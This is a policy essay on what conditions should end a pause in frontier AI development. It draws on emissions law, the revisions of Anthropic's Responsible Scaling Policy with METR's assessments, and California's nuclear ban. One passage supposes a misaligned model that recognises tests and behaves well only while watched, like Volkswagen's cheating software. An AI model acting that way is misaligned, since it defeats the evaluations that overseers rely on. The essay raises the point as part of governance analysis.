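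Patent data suggest that the law caused much of the research. Lee and colleagues found 2,098 successful patent applications by firms for emission controls between 1970 and 1998, and compared their timing with the estimated cost of complying with the rules. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the time of the two most demanding laws. Both carmakers and their suppliers responded, and the association was stronger for the stricter 1970 law.

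The number of patents began to fall in the mid-1970s and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s. Lee and colleagues think the delays may have reduced the pressure, and that carmakers may already have developed the three-way converter by then. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and the study could not show whether the work displaced other research.

Credible enforcement may also have mattered. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) examines how the government implemented the 1970 law. In an earlier paper, Gerard and Lave compared the law with a rule from the same period that required airbags or similar protection, which progressed much more slowly. As Lee, Hounshell and Veloso summarise their explanation in *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007), the EPA had to rely on Congress for delays, while the road safety agency could postpone its own deadlines,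 so carmakers found the safety rule easier to resist. Lee et al. think this explanation gives too little weight to differences between the technologies. If Gerard and Lave are right, though, an exit condition will draw more research when its judges cannot relax it themselves.

### What carmakers had that alignment researchers lack

The most important difference is that nobody can express "alignment is solved" as a number, like the limit in grams per mile that carmakers had to meet. An engineer could run a car through a standard driving test, collect the exhaust and compare it with that limit. Carmakers therefore knew what they had to achieve, could see whether each prototype came closer, and could prove it when they succeeded.

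Even a good measurement can be cheated. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and fully controlled emissions only during it. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. A misaligned model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ended, but the equivalent of a road test would be deploying the model, when a failure could be catastrophic.

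A numerical target also let the government compromise. When carmakers could not meet the 90% target in time, the EPA set a limit partway there, and pollution still fell. Partial progress on alignment is harder to credit because nobody knows what fraction of the problem a given result solves, or whether solving half of it would make a powerful model any safer.

Carmakers also had a plausible technology to develop. *Innovation and Technology Policy* argues that regulators need to know enough about the possible technologies and the industry's ability to innovate to set an effective standard. Without that knowledge, they may force companies to develop something that costs too much or doesn't work. In 1970, engineers disagreed about whether catalysts could be made cheap and durable enough for cars, but the chemistry was familiar. Alignment researchers disagree about whether any current method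 could work for superintelligence.

The 1970 law is also only indirect evidence about a pause, because carmakers never had to stop selling cars. They worked under the threat of a future ban, as AI developers would before a pause, and the government postponed the deadline when they were not ready. The delay led to some additional air pollution. Extending the deadline for AI developers in the same way would let them build the models that the condition was supposed to prevent.

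The precedent therefore fits Russell's red lines better than it fits "solve alignment first". Regulators could specify a forbidden behaviour, such as a system copying itself to other computers, and demand stronger evidence than developers can now provide. Gu (2025), in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, reports that Russell favours this approach because general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for anyone to define safety easily, but people can list behaviour they definitely don't want. As Russell told the senators, a system that satisfied such requirements could still do harm.

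### Supporters who would want the condition anyway

Many people who want developers to solve alignment first would welcome extra alignment research but would support the condition even if it produced none. They think that resuming earlier would be too dangerous, and that a ban that prevents a catastrophe succeeds even if every paused company closes its alignment team. In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, and PauseAI would accept a ban that never ended.

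Carlsmith shares much of their concern but thinks the pace of research should affect how long a pause lasts, because waiting also does harm. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He reasons that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects the first few years of a pause to achieve this easily, but is less confident about decades. He therefore warns against refusing to resume until there is a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts.

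His calculation assumes that humanity should build superintelligence eventually. People who would accept a permanent ban reject that assumption, so they would not treat slow progress on alignment as a reason to resume.

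## What happened when a company's own targets looked out of reach

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, with ASL-4 and ASL-5 still ahead. In February 2026 it abandoned the higher levels, before it had judged that any of its models needed them. Because the company, the policy and many of the staff were the same, these two efforts are the closest thing in AI to a comparison between an achievable condition and an aspirational one.

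### What ASL-4 and ASL-5 implied

People generally understood what the two unfinished standards would involve. If a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers and perhaps make its filters withstand the same attackers. A lower threshold for AI research capability already required the affirmative case, a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned models.

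Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the protections those thresholds required in that time, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the use of models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. He also thought slowing down would be a mistake for Anthropic unless the rest of the industry did the same.

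To defend this judgement, Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that SL5, the highest level on its security scale, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, equates the old policy's ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level lower. RAND's finding about SL5 doesn't show how long SL4 would take, so the claim that ASL-4 was out of reach depends more on Karnofsky's own view.

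Others in the field shared some of his doubts. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, advises companies on these policies. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), he said there was debate about whether a company could keep a determined state out at all or only delay it. Someone had told him that a 30-person start-up might have to halt its research and put the whole team on security to meet the stricter requirements.

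### Long shots, small steps and pressure on the tests

Karnofsky describes three effects on Anthropic. First, the urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared because the new goals were "daunting and abstract".

The second concerned what people worked on. The company could try "Hail Marys", projects that might produce very strong protection but would probably waste a lot of money and energy. Or it could keep improving security bit by bit and hope that the requirements would not apply soon, because either governments imposed a pause or AI progress slowed. Neither option was a plan to meet the standard by a particular date.

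The third effect was on the tests that decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. That could have badly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little good for anyone else. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

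Suppose testers think a model is as likely as not to have crossed a line. Assuming that it has would delay the company by a few weeks if the required safeguards are nearly finished, but by two years if they would take that long to build. The company therefore has a far stronger reason to demand more evidence when the delay is longer, even if the existing evidence is the same. This means a very demanding condition can delay the start of the pause it is supposed to govern. Anthropic, however, did treat Claude Opus 4 as if it had crossed the line for ASL-3.

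Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, three months before ASL-3 took effect, so he was not a neutral observer. His colleague Drake Thomas, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, also thinks that fixed thresholds tied to a halt led to poor priorities and distorted people's incentives and beliefs. Both work for Anthropic, which benefited from the change. Oliver Habryka, one of its harshest critics, agreed that the old policy was "obviously unworkable", which supports the claim that Anthropic could not have kept to it, but he offered no evidence about pressure on the tests.

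### How Anthropic ruled out its research threshold

The public record allows a partial check on that pressure. The lower research threshold was the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. When the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and again with Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it noted that this ability was getting harder to rule out with confidence. In the policy's update log for February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that such decisions required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

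Anthropic supplemented that decision with a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it published on 10 February. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly.

A sabotage report covers much of the same material as the affirmative case, so Anthropic did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required while maintaining that no model had crossed it. One could call this caution in a doubtful case or a way to avoid an official admission. Mowshowitz thought that by the time of Opus 4.6 the company was mostly making decisions based on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

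The episode is only a weak test of Karnofsky's account, because crossing this threshold would not have forced a pause. It would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument, which it was more or less writing anyway. Fear of a halt should have had little influence unless staff worried that admitting a model had crossed the lower threshold would bring the higher one closer. The simpler explanation is that nobody had a good way to measure whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

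Doubtful reasoning also continued after Anthropic removed the pause. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 Risk Report, the first under the new policy, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew on a survey of how staff used the models. METR considered this weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions and how they were framed, and its own earlier findings that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating any job.

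### What version 3 dropped and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The table compares it with version 2.2.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| Levels above ASL-3 | Named, never fully defined | Removed |
| Security against state-backed theft | Required of Anthropic at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
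| AI research thresholds | An entry-level researcher's job; two years' progress in one | Two years' progress in one |
| Public reporting | Whether safeguards meet the required standard | How much risk there is, every three to six months |
| Future targets | Whatever would keep risk acceptable | A published roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic promised to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguards already in place. But it dropped its promise to make an affirmative case, although its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

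A conditional commitment to pause remains in an appendix. If Anthropic has a model that meets the research threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay also ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, so a rival could end it by catching up. If every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic also commits to match them or delay until it can.

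Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It deserves some credit for rejecting that option openly.

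It could also have kept the old policy until a model crossed a threshold. Karnofsky considered this and mostly rejected it because he thought the old requirements were distorting work every day and that staff could not follow two incompatible plans at once. He also feared that other companies would learn from a last-minute change to scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

### The case for ambitious but achievable targets

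Karnofsky's main lesson is that a public target works best when it is "ambitious but achievable". He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record.

The old targets were instead based on what it would take to make the risk low. Karnofsky had helped promote that approach, and says it once seemed sensible because he expected companies to object to anything they could not do. He also thought that some apparently impossible requirements might turn out to be feasible, and that it was useful to agree on what was desirable even if nobody could yet deliver it. He did not expect people to treat the results as hard commitments that were very difficult to revise.

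He adds that goals should be robustly beneficial, meaning they should still look worthwhile if circumstances change. For example, moderate protection against jailbreaks on many subjects might prevent more harm than very strong protection on a few. When Anthropic drew up its roadmap, it asked who would have to contribute to each goal and whether those people thought it was doable. It also tried to imagine futures in which it would regret the commitment. One resulting goal was to develop a method of attacking its own systems that would outperform the hundreds of outsiders in its prize programme.

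Karnofsky bases this lesson on very few cases, all at one company, and he classified them after he knew how they had turned out. The lesson also covers only part of what matters for an exit condition, because a target chosen for being achievable may barely reduce the danger. To address this, Version 3 sets out what the whole industry ought to do alongside what Anthropic will do, and requires Risk Reports to discuss the gap between the two. That can work for a company that is going to continue anyway. But if a government used a similar roadmap as an exit condition, developers could complete every item and resume while the gap remained.

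### Objections to the rewrite

Mowshowitz and Habryka both thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its commitments, but they also thought it had broken promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to support the company or work there. Mowshowitz argued that the broken promises would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. He advised readers to treat Anthropic's new commitments as statements of intent.

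He also objected to Karnofsky's theory of incentives. He expected Anthropic to invest too little in its safeguards if it no longer had to stop when they fell short. He thought a list of goals would not help enough, because missing one would not look bad enough. Painter gave this some support in his 2025 talk, where he reported that companies with if-then policies hired more people for security and safety because their leaders realised that this work could one day limit how fast they developed new models.

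Karnofsky replies that embarrassment had always been the main source of pressure and that staff never had to sacrifice everything else to meet the old policy's goals. His position and Mowshowitz's can be reconciled. Suppose a company would lose 1,000 units of value from a pause, and its managers see a one-in-twenty chance that their leaders would accept one instead of amending the policy. The expected loss is 50 units, so the threat justifies a safeguard that uses up 40 units but not one that uses up 400. On these numbers, the threat encouraged work on ASL-3, as Mowshowitz says, but could not have produced ASL-4, as Karnofsky says.

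The threat of a pause was probably not very credible. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and Karnofsky does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. If a law made a pause certain, avoiding one would be worth the full 1,000.

Painter had a different worry about version 3. In remarks to Time that Mowshowitz quotes, he welcomed the public reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Outsiders can notice when a threshold triggers a halt, but they may miss the change when a Risk Report describes somewhat more risk than the last one. Karnofsky doubts that the old thresholds would have worked as an alarm, because there may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince anyone that it is high.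 He expected that if Anthropic had stopped during that period, people would have dismissed it as alarmist while its competitors raced ahead.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have left it behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have rewarded it for claiming that it contributed little to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they prefer. They still worry that Anthropic will be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also say that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals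 and judges its own progress.

### Escape clauses at three companies

Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended this to any case where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

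OpenAI wrote its own version in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind wrote one in the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

| Policy | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it must do if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation |
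| OpenAI, 2025 | It has rigorously confirmed that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's clause is the hardest to invoke, because the rival's system has to exist already and OpenAI has to remain the safer of the two. Anthropic could invoke its clause based on a forecast. Google DeepMind's clause is closer to a general reservation, and an outsider would struggle to tell when the company had invoked it or whether it had done so fairly.

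All three let a company lower its safeguards because of what somebody else does. In a pause, such a clause would give developers a second way to resume. If the official condition requires years of research, paused developers will watch this clause more closely than the condition itself, and each will have a reason to exaggerate its rivals' progress. Painter wanted companies to specify their duties in this situation, including how they would keep the public informed and what would count as asking governments to intervene.

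Under Anthropic's old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, the company started from a high level of protection and could lower it if others did not keep up. Under version 3, it starts from a lower level and will raise it if others raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

### Difficulty, acting alone and the freedom to amend

Anthropic also adopted ASL-3 without other companies, and was just as free to amend it. It narrowed the security requirement but did most of the work the standard required. Neither acting alone nor being free to amend a target is therefore enough to make it fail. The obvious difference is that ASL-4 was harder to meet, although its requirements were also far vaguer.

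The work stalled because it was difficult, but competition had a lot to do with Anthropic's decision to change the policy rather than follow it and prepare to stop. Karnofsky allows that a long slowdown might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to slow down too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping the company's model training while competitors were "blazing ahead" would not help anyone.

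But Anthropic was acting on a forecast. In version 3.4 of its policy, it concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz also points out that the old escape clause already covered the case where a rival crossed a threshold first. The new policy allows Anthropic to cross first, which goes further than the argument about competition requires.

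The change was possible because Anthropic was free to amend its own requirements, and some critics conclude that this freedom should be taken away. Fixing the wording of a demanding condition would only partly solve the problem unless someone outside the company also decided when the condition took effect. If a government had written ASL-4 into law in 2025 and changed nothing else, Anthropic could not have rewritten the requirement, but it would still have run the tests that decided whether the requirement applied. The pressure on those tests would have been greater, because the company would have had no other way to avoid the requirement.

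All of this happened before any pause. A company that has already paused cannot avoid the condition by finding that its model falls short of a threshold, so the same pressure would presumably fall on whoever decides whether the condition has been met.

### A moving threshold

Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 2026. Two of those revisions changed the research threshold, which had become the most important part of the document.

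Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) clarified that the test was a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In its example, if the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean growth of about 81-fold. The company had to compare actual or expected progress with the progress it would have made without significant help from AI.

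Version 3.4, from July, also required progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much to the research. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed because good ideas had become harder to find, but help from AI kept it at the old speed, this could count as a doubling under the April wording but not under the July wording. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not indicate, and that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

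The reasoning is sensible, but the revision made the threshold harder to cross just as the company was getting close to it. A May revision had likewise rewritten the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It was no longer enough for the model to help a well-resourced team; it had to be able to replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. But the May revision also lowered the scale of harm that counted, from far beyond the COVID-19 pandemic to comparable with it or worse.

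### November 2026

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

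Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private version that METR had access to. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible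 that they had already crossed the threshold.

These findings count against one of the main arguments for version 3. Karnofsky had expected writing honestly about risk to become easier once a bad result no longer forced a pause. By August the promise to pause had been gone for six months, and the public report was still more reassuring than the private one. Commercial secrecy may explain some of the difference, but a company could state its uncertainty about a number without revealing the calculation behind it.

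Anthropic's position then changed within about a week. In an amended share prospectus on 2 November, the company warned that it might soon meet the threshold. According to Yang Liang (2026), in a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, the company had not yet found that any current model exceeded the threshold. It also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued that the threshold "has already been crossed". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require researchers' labour to become roughly ten times as productive, because progress also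 depends on computing power and gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the documentation concerns a single model and the declaration concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

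The declaration is better evidence for Karnofsky's view than the August report. Anthropic relied on a forecast to announce that it had crossed its most serious line, when it could have waited for proof. Under version 2.2, a very similar finding would have required security against state-backed hackers and, without it, a pause. It is hard to imagine the company volunteering that finding so early. But the evidence is weaker because METR had spent weeks inside the company and had just published its own estimate, and because, as Yang observes, the disclosures also showed investors how far ahead Anthropic's technology was. A declaration that would once have threatened the business may therefore have helped it.

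Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold called for the measures on Anthropic's roadmap, such as ambitious security projects, central records of AI development and closer checks on how Claude behaves, and for outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic would have to delay development only if it had clear evidence of a lead, or if all its competitors with comparable models had strong safety measures that it could not match. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it would bring in embedded outside evaluators on its own and do the rest only if the whole industry joined in.

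In Karnofsky's theory, embarrassment holds a company to its targets. The reaction to the February rewrite shows that a company can also be embarrassed by dropping one. According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or retreating from its core safety promises. Despite the criticism, Anthropic had not restored its general promise to pause by the time it declared the threshold met in November.

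## Lobbying to weaken or lift a condition

A paused developer can try to meet the exit condition or try to get it changed. In the simple model above, it spends its money on whichever route is easier. A real company would also consider when each route might succeed, which is hard to estimate for meeting an open-ended condition.

Suppose a company loses 10 units of profit for every month it is paused. If the condition for resuming is a security standard that its engineers expect to meet within a year, the delay costs about 120 units, and a two-year campaign to repeal the standard would be pointless because the company expects to meet it sooner. If the condition is "alignment is solved", the head of research cannot give the board a date for meeting it, however good the team is. A lobbying campaign can be planned around legislative sessions and elections, so it may be the only plan with a schedule,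 even if its chance of success is one in five.

A company also has less to gain from lobbying against a condition it can meet, because success saves it only the delay and the cost of compliance. If compliance costs 80 units and resuming is worth 1,000, the company can get most of the 1,000 without lobbying. If it has no hope of meeting the condition, successful lobbying is worth the full 1,000.

### Arguing about what counts as solved

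A condition that depends on judgement gives lobbyists more people to persuade. A developer could fund sympathetic researchers, publicise its best test results, and press for friendly experts on the panel that decides. Some of this would be real safety research, so outsiders would struggle to tell compliance from lobbying.

Finke considers letting a council of experts decide whether development can resume, perhaps by estimating how likely AI would then be to cause a catastrophe. A government could still disagree with the council because it worries more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or because it is more or less cautious. A company that could not convince the council might therefore convince a minister that the council was answering the wrong question.

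Replacing the judgement with an expiry date would not keep politics out. Finke warns that a fixed end date lets everyone with an interest in the outcome concentrate their efforts on the renewal vote.

### Lobbying over where the bar is set

Achievable conditions attract a different kind of lobbying, over their details. Somebody has to decide which attackers a security standard covers, how long testers get to break a filter, and how many failures are acceptable. Each choice is worth money to the companies affected, and a change can be small enough that few people notice it. Anthropic's 2025 revision on insiders, for example, was officially a minor change to a footnote. A regulator in charge of an exit condition could expect many requests for small changes, each with a plausible technical reason.

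Some companies might want a stricter standard. If a standard costs $50 million a year to meet, that is 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. A large developer that already meets the standard could gain more from the delay to its smaller rivals than it spends on compliance. It would then have reason to defend the standard at its current level and oppose anything stricter. Security might still be good under that standard, but the level would be based on what the large developer had already built, which may be well short of what is needed to address the danger.

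It is hard to tell from outside whether a company supports strict rules out of real concern. One rough test is whether it asks for rules that it does not yet meet. Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry than it will promise on its own, which counts in its favour. But a recommendation puts little burden on the company until a government acts on it.

### Interests in keeping a pause going

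Some people would also spend money to prolong a pause after the danger had passed, as Finke warns. The obvious candidates include a company with the best model on the market, since nobody could release a better one, and a country using the pause to catch up in other ways.

The wording of a condition affects how someone could keep it from being met. If development may resume only after a period without serious AI incidents, someone could stage an incident. If it may resume only once a global AI project exists, and the agreement requires a particular country to take part, that country can keep everyone else waiting by staying out. If the condition is as vague as "alignment is solved", someone can simply argue that it hasn't been met, because some doubt will always remain.

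### California's ban on new nuclear plants

In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. The ban is still in force, so it offers fifty years of evidence about a condition that the companies bound by it could not meet themselves.

California's 1976 nuclear laws began as a compromise. Campaigners had put a stricter measure, Proposition 15, on the June 1976 ballot. Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, explains that the legislature passed three more moderate laws just before the vote to make the measure less appealing. Most utilities supported these laws for the same reason, according to the historical note in San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*. Voters rejected Proposition 15, and the three laws took effect.

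The most important one is section 25524.2 of the state's Public Resources Code. The text in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019) sets out the following steps:

1. The California Energy Commission must find that a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanent disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it.
2. The commission reports this finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it by majority vote within 100 legislative days.
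3. If the commission reconsiders and stands by its finding, the legislature can overturn it only by passing a statute through both houses.

The commission can make its finding before a disposal site is open, but Tarlock notes that by 1983 the state had not said what would count as "demonstrated". The law also exempts four reactors by name, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre, so their owners could keep them while every new project had to wait.

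### An exemption bill and a lawsuit

San Diego Gas & Electric had the most to lose, because it had bought desert land for a two-reactor plant called Sundesert and had told the state of its plans in February 1976. The company could not create a national system for nuclear waste, but it could ask legislators to let its own project proceed. An assemblyman introduced a bill to do this in mid-1977.

In December the Energy Commission gave the $3 billion project preliminary approval at half its planned size. A month later it urged the legislature not to exempt the plant, because no nuclear plant had a safe way to dispose of its waste. The state Senate voted 21 to 10 for the exemption anyway. An Assembly committee then rejected it, by nine votes to four according to Hutchison's *California may drop nuclear-power plans*, and the project ended. State Senator Alfred Alquist, whose name is on the act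 that the 1976 laws amended, also tried to bypass the legislature with an initiative. *Nuclear Generation Of Electric Power* (1978) would have exempted certain projects that were before the commission by the end of 1976, but it failed to qualify for the ballot.

Utilities also challenged the ban in court, with the federal government's support. They argued that only federal regulators could decide whether nuclear power was safe, and that the ban frustrated a national policy of promoting it. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld section 25524.2. It agreed that states could not regulate nuclear safety, but accepted California's explanation that the law was about economics, since nobody could say what a plant would cost without knowing what would happen to its waste.

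Tarlock approved of the result but called the reasoning a fiction, because nobody can separate the two purposes. The Energy Commission's advice on Sundesert supports him, because it was about safety. The ban survived partly because its drafters had stated the right purpose, so a legislature writing an exit condition for AI would need to consider legal challenges as well as technical tests.

### Effects on reactor building and waste disposal

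Sundesert is the clearest case of a plant the ban helped stop, although it also faced objections about earthquake faults and whether the region needed the power. The ban's wider effect is hard to measure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court upholds state A-plant bans* (1983) reported that California and seven other states had effectively barred new reactors, and that the ruling could bring the industry close to a standstill. But companies across the country were already starting no new reactors and only finishing those under construction. According to the World Nuclear Association's *United States of America* (2026), no American reactor began construction between 1977 and 2013. California might have built few new plants even without the ban.

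There is little sign that the ban sped up work on waste. Science was not the main obstacle. In the 1980s, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Managing the Nation's Commercial High-Level Radioactive Waste* reported that studies had found no insurmountable technical problems with burying the waste in mined repositories. Congress had passed a law in 1982 to create such a repository, and the government was supposed to start taking spent fuel by 1998.

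The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that in 1987 Congress named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for a spent fuel repository. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later concluded that a repository there would meet the applicable standards once the government had resolved land and water rights and completed further environmental review. By then the Obama administration had halted the project, citing Nevada's opposition, and Congress has provided no new funding for it since the 2010 fiscal year. About 99,000 tonnes of spent fuel had accumulated by May 2026, nearly all of it at the plants that produced it. In July the Department of Energy named five states as finalists to host nuclear "campuses", which could include disposal sites.

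Utilities across the country paid fees for the repository under federal law, and California's electricity customers contributed billions of dollars, according to the California Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 2647* (2026). The money could fund geological studies, but it could not secure Nevada's consent. Only the federal government could meet California's condition, but it lost little from the ban and had joined the lawsuit against it.

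The moratorium may have discouraged some research within California. The sponsor of a 2026 bill, quoted in the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), said state agencies had left new nuclear power out of their 2021 modelling of clean electricity because of it.

### Fifty years of attempts to get around the ban

The Energy Commission has never found that the condition is met. Legislators have instead tried to repeal or narrow the ban. Every bill in the table failed in the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources, which lists them in its analysis.

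| Year | Proposal |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Repeal the ban |
| 2008 | Replace it with conditions on earthquake risk, cooling water and waste storage |
| 2008 and 2009 | Exempt the first plant to obtain an early federal site permit from the state's certification laws |
| 2023 and 2025 | Exempt small reactors of up to 300 megawatts |
| 2026 | Exempt microreactors |

These attempts came when reactors looked like a good investment, not when a repository was closer to opening. After Congress created new subsidies in 2005, companies had announced plans for up to 30 reactors by late 2008, but they shelved most of them as natural gas became cheaper. The committee lists no bills between 2009 and 2023. Electricity demand has risen more recently, and Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) reported that AI's power needs were part of the pressure on the ban.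 This pattern fits the model, in which a bigger prize draws more lobbying, but a handful of bills is too few to establish it.

Another bill, AB 2647, got further because it proposed a smaller change. It originally would have exempted modern reactor designs that federal regulators had licensed since 2005, and had the support of Southern California Edison's parent company, construction unions and the reactor developer Radiant Industries. In April 2026 its author replaced the exemption with a study. The Assembly approved the final version by 71 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 30 September.

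The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), keeps the ban but requires the Energy Commission to assess nuclear power by 1 January 2028 and recommend changes to the law, including to the ban. It also describes the workforce that the legislature wants for reactors built after such changes. Opponents complained that an earlier version would produce a biased study. The dispute is therefore now about the evidence that legislators will read when they next consider the ban.

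Some of the ban's defenders want to keep it for reasons unrelated to waste. In *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, an article for the Sierra Club, Christie (2026) argues that wind, solar and storage probably make new reactors unnecessary, and that new designs need decades of operation before anyone can rely on them. Both arguments would still apply if a waste repository opened. Others have tried to extend the condition to working reactors. A proposed initiative described in the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *The California Nuclear Waste Act* (2013) would have shut them immediately. The waste problem remains unsolved, so California's ban has not yet tested Finke's prediction that some people would prolong a pause after the danger had passed, but defenders like these might try to prolong the ban once the problem is solved.

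### When the bound parties cannot meet the condition

American carmakers lobbied to delay the Clean Air Act's limits, but they could also meet them by fitting catalytic converters. California's utilities had no way to meet the state's condition for new nuclear plants themselves. They could build again only through exemption, repeal or litigation, and they or their allies tried all three. Several proposed conditions for resuming AI development, including strong public support and a globally monitored AI project, have the same weakness, because AI developers could not meet them on their own.

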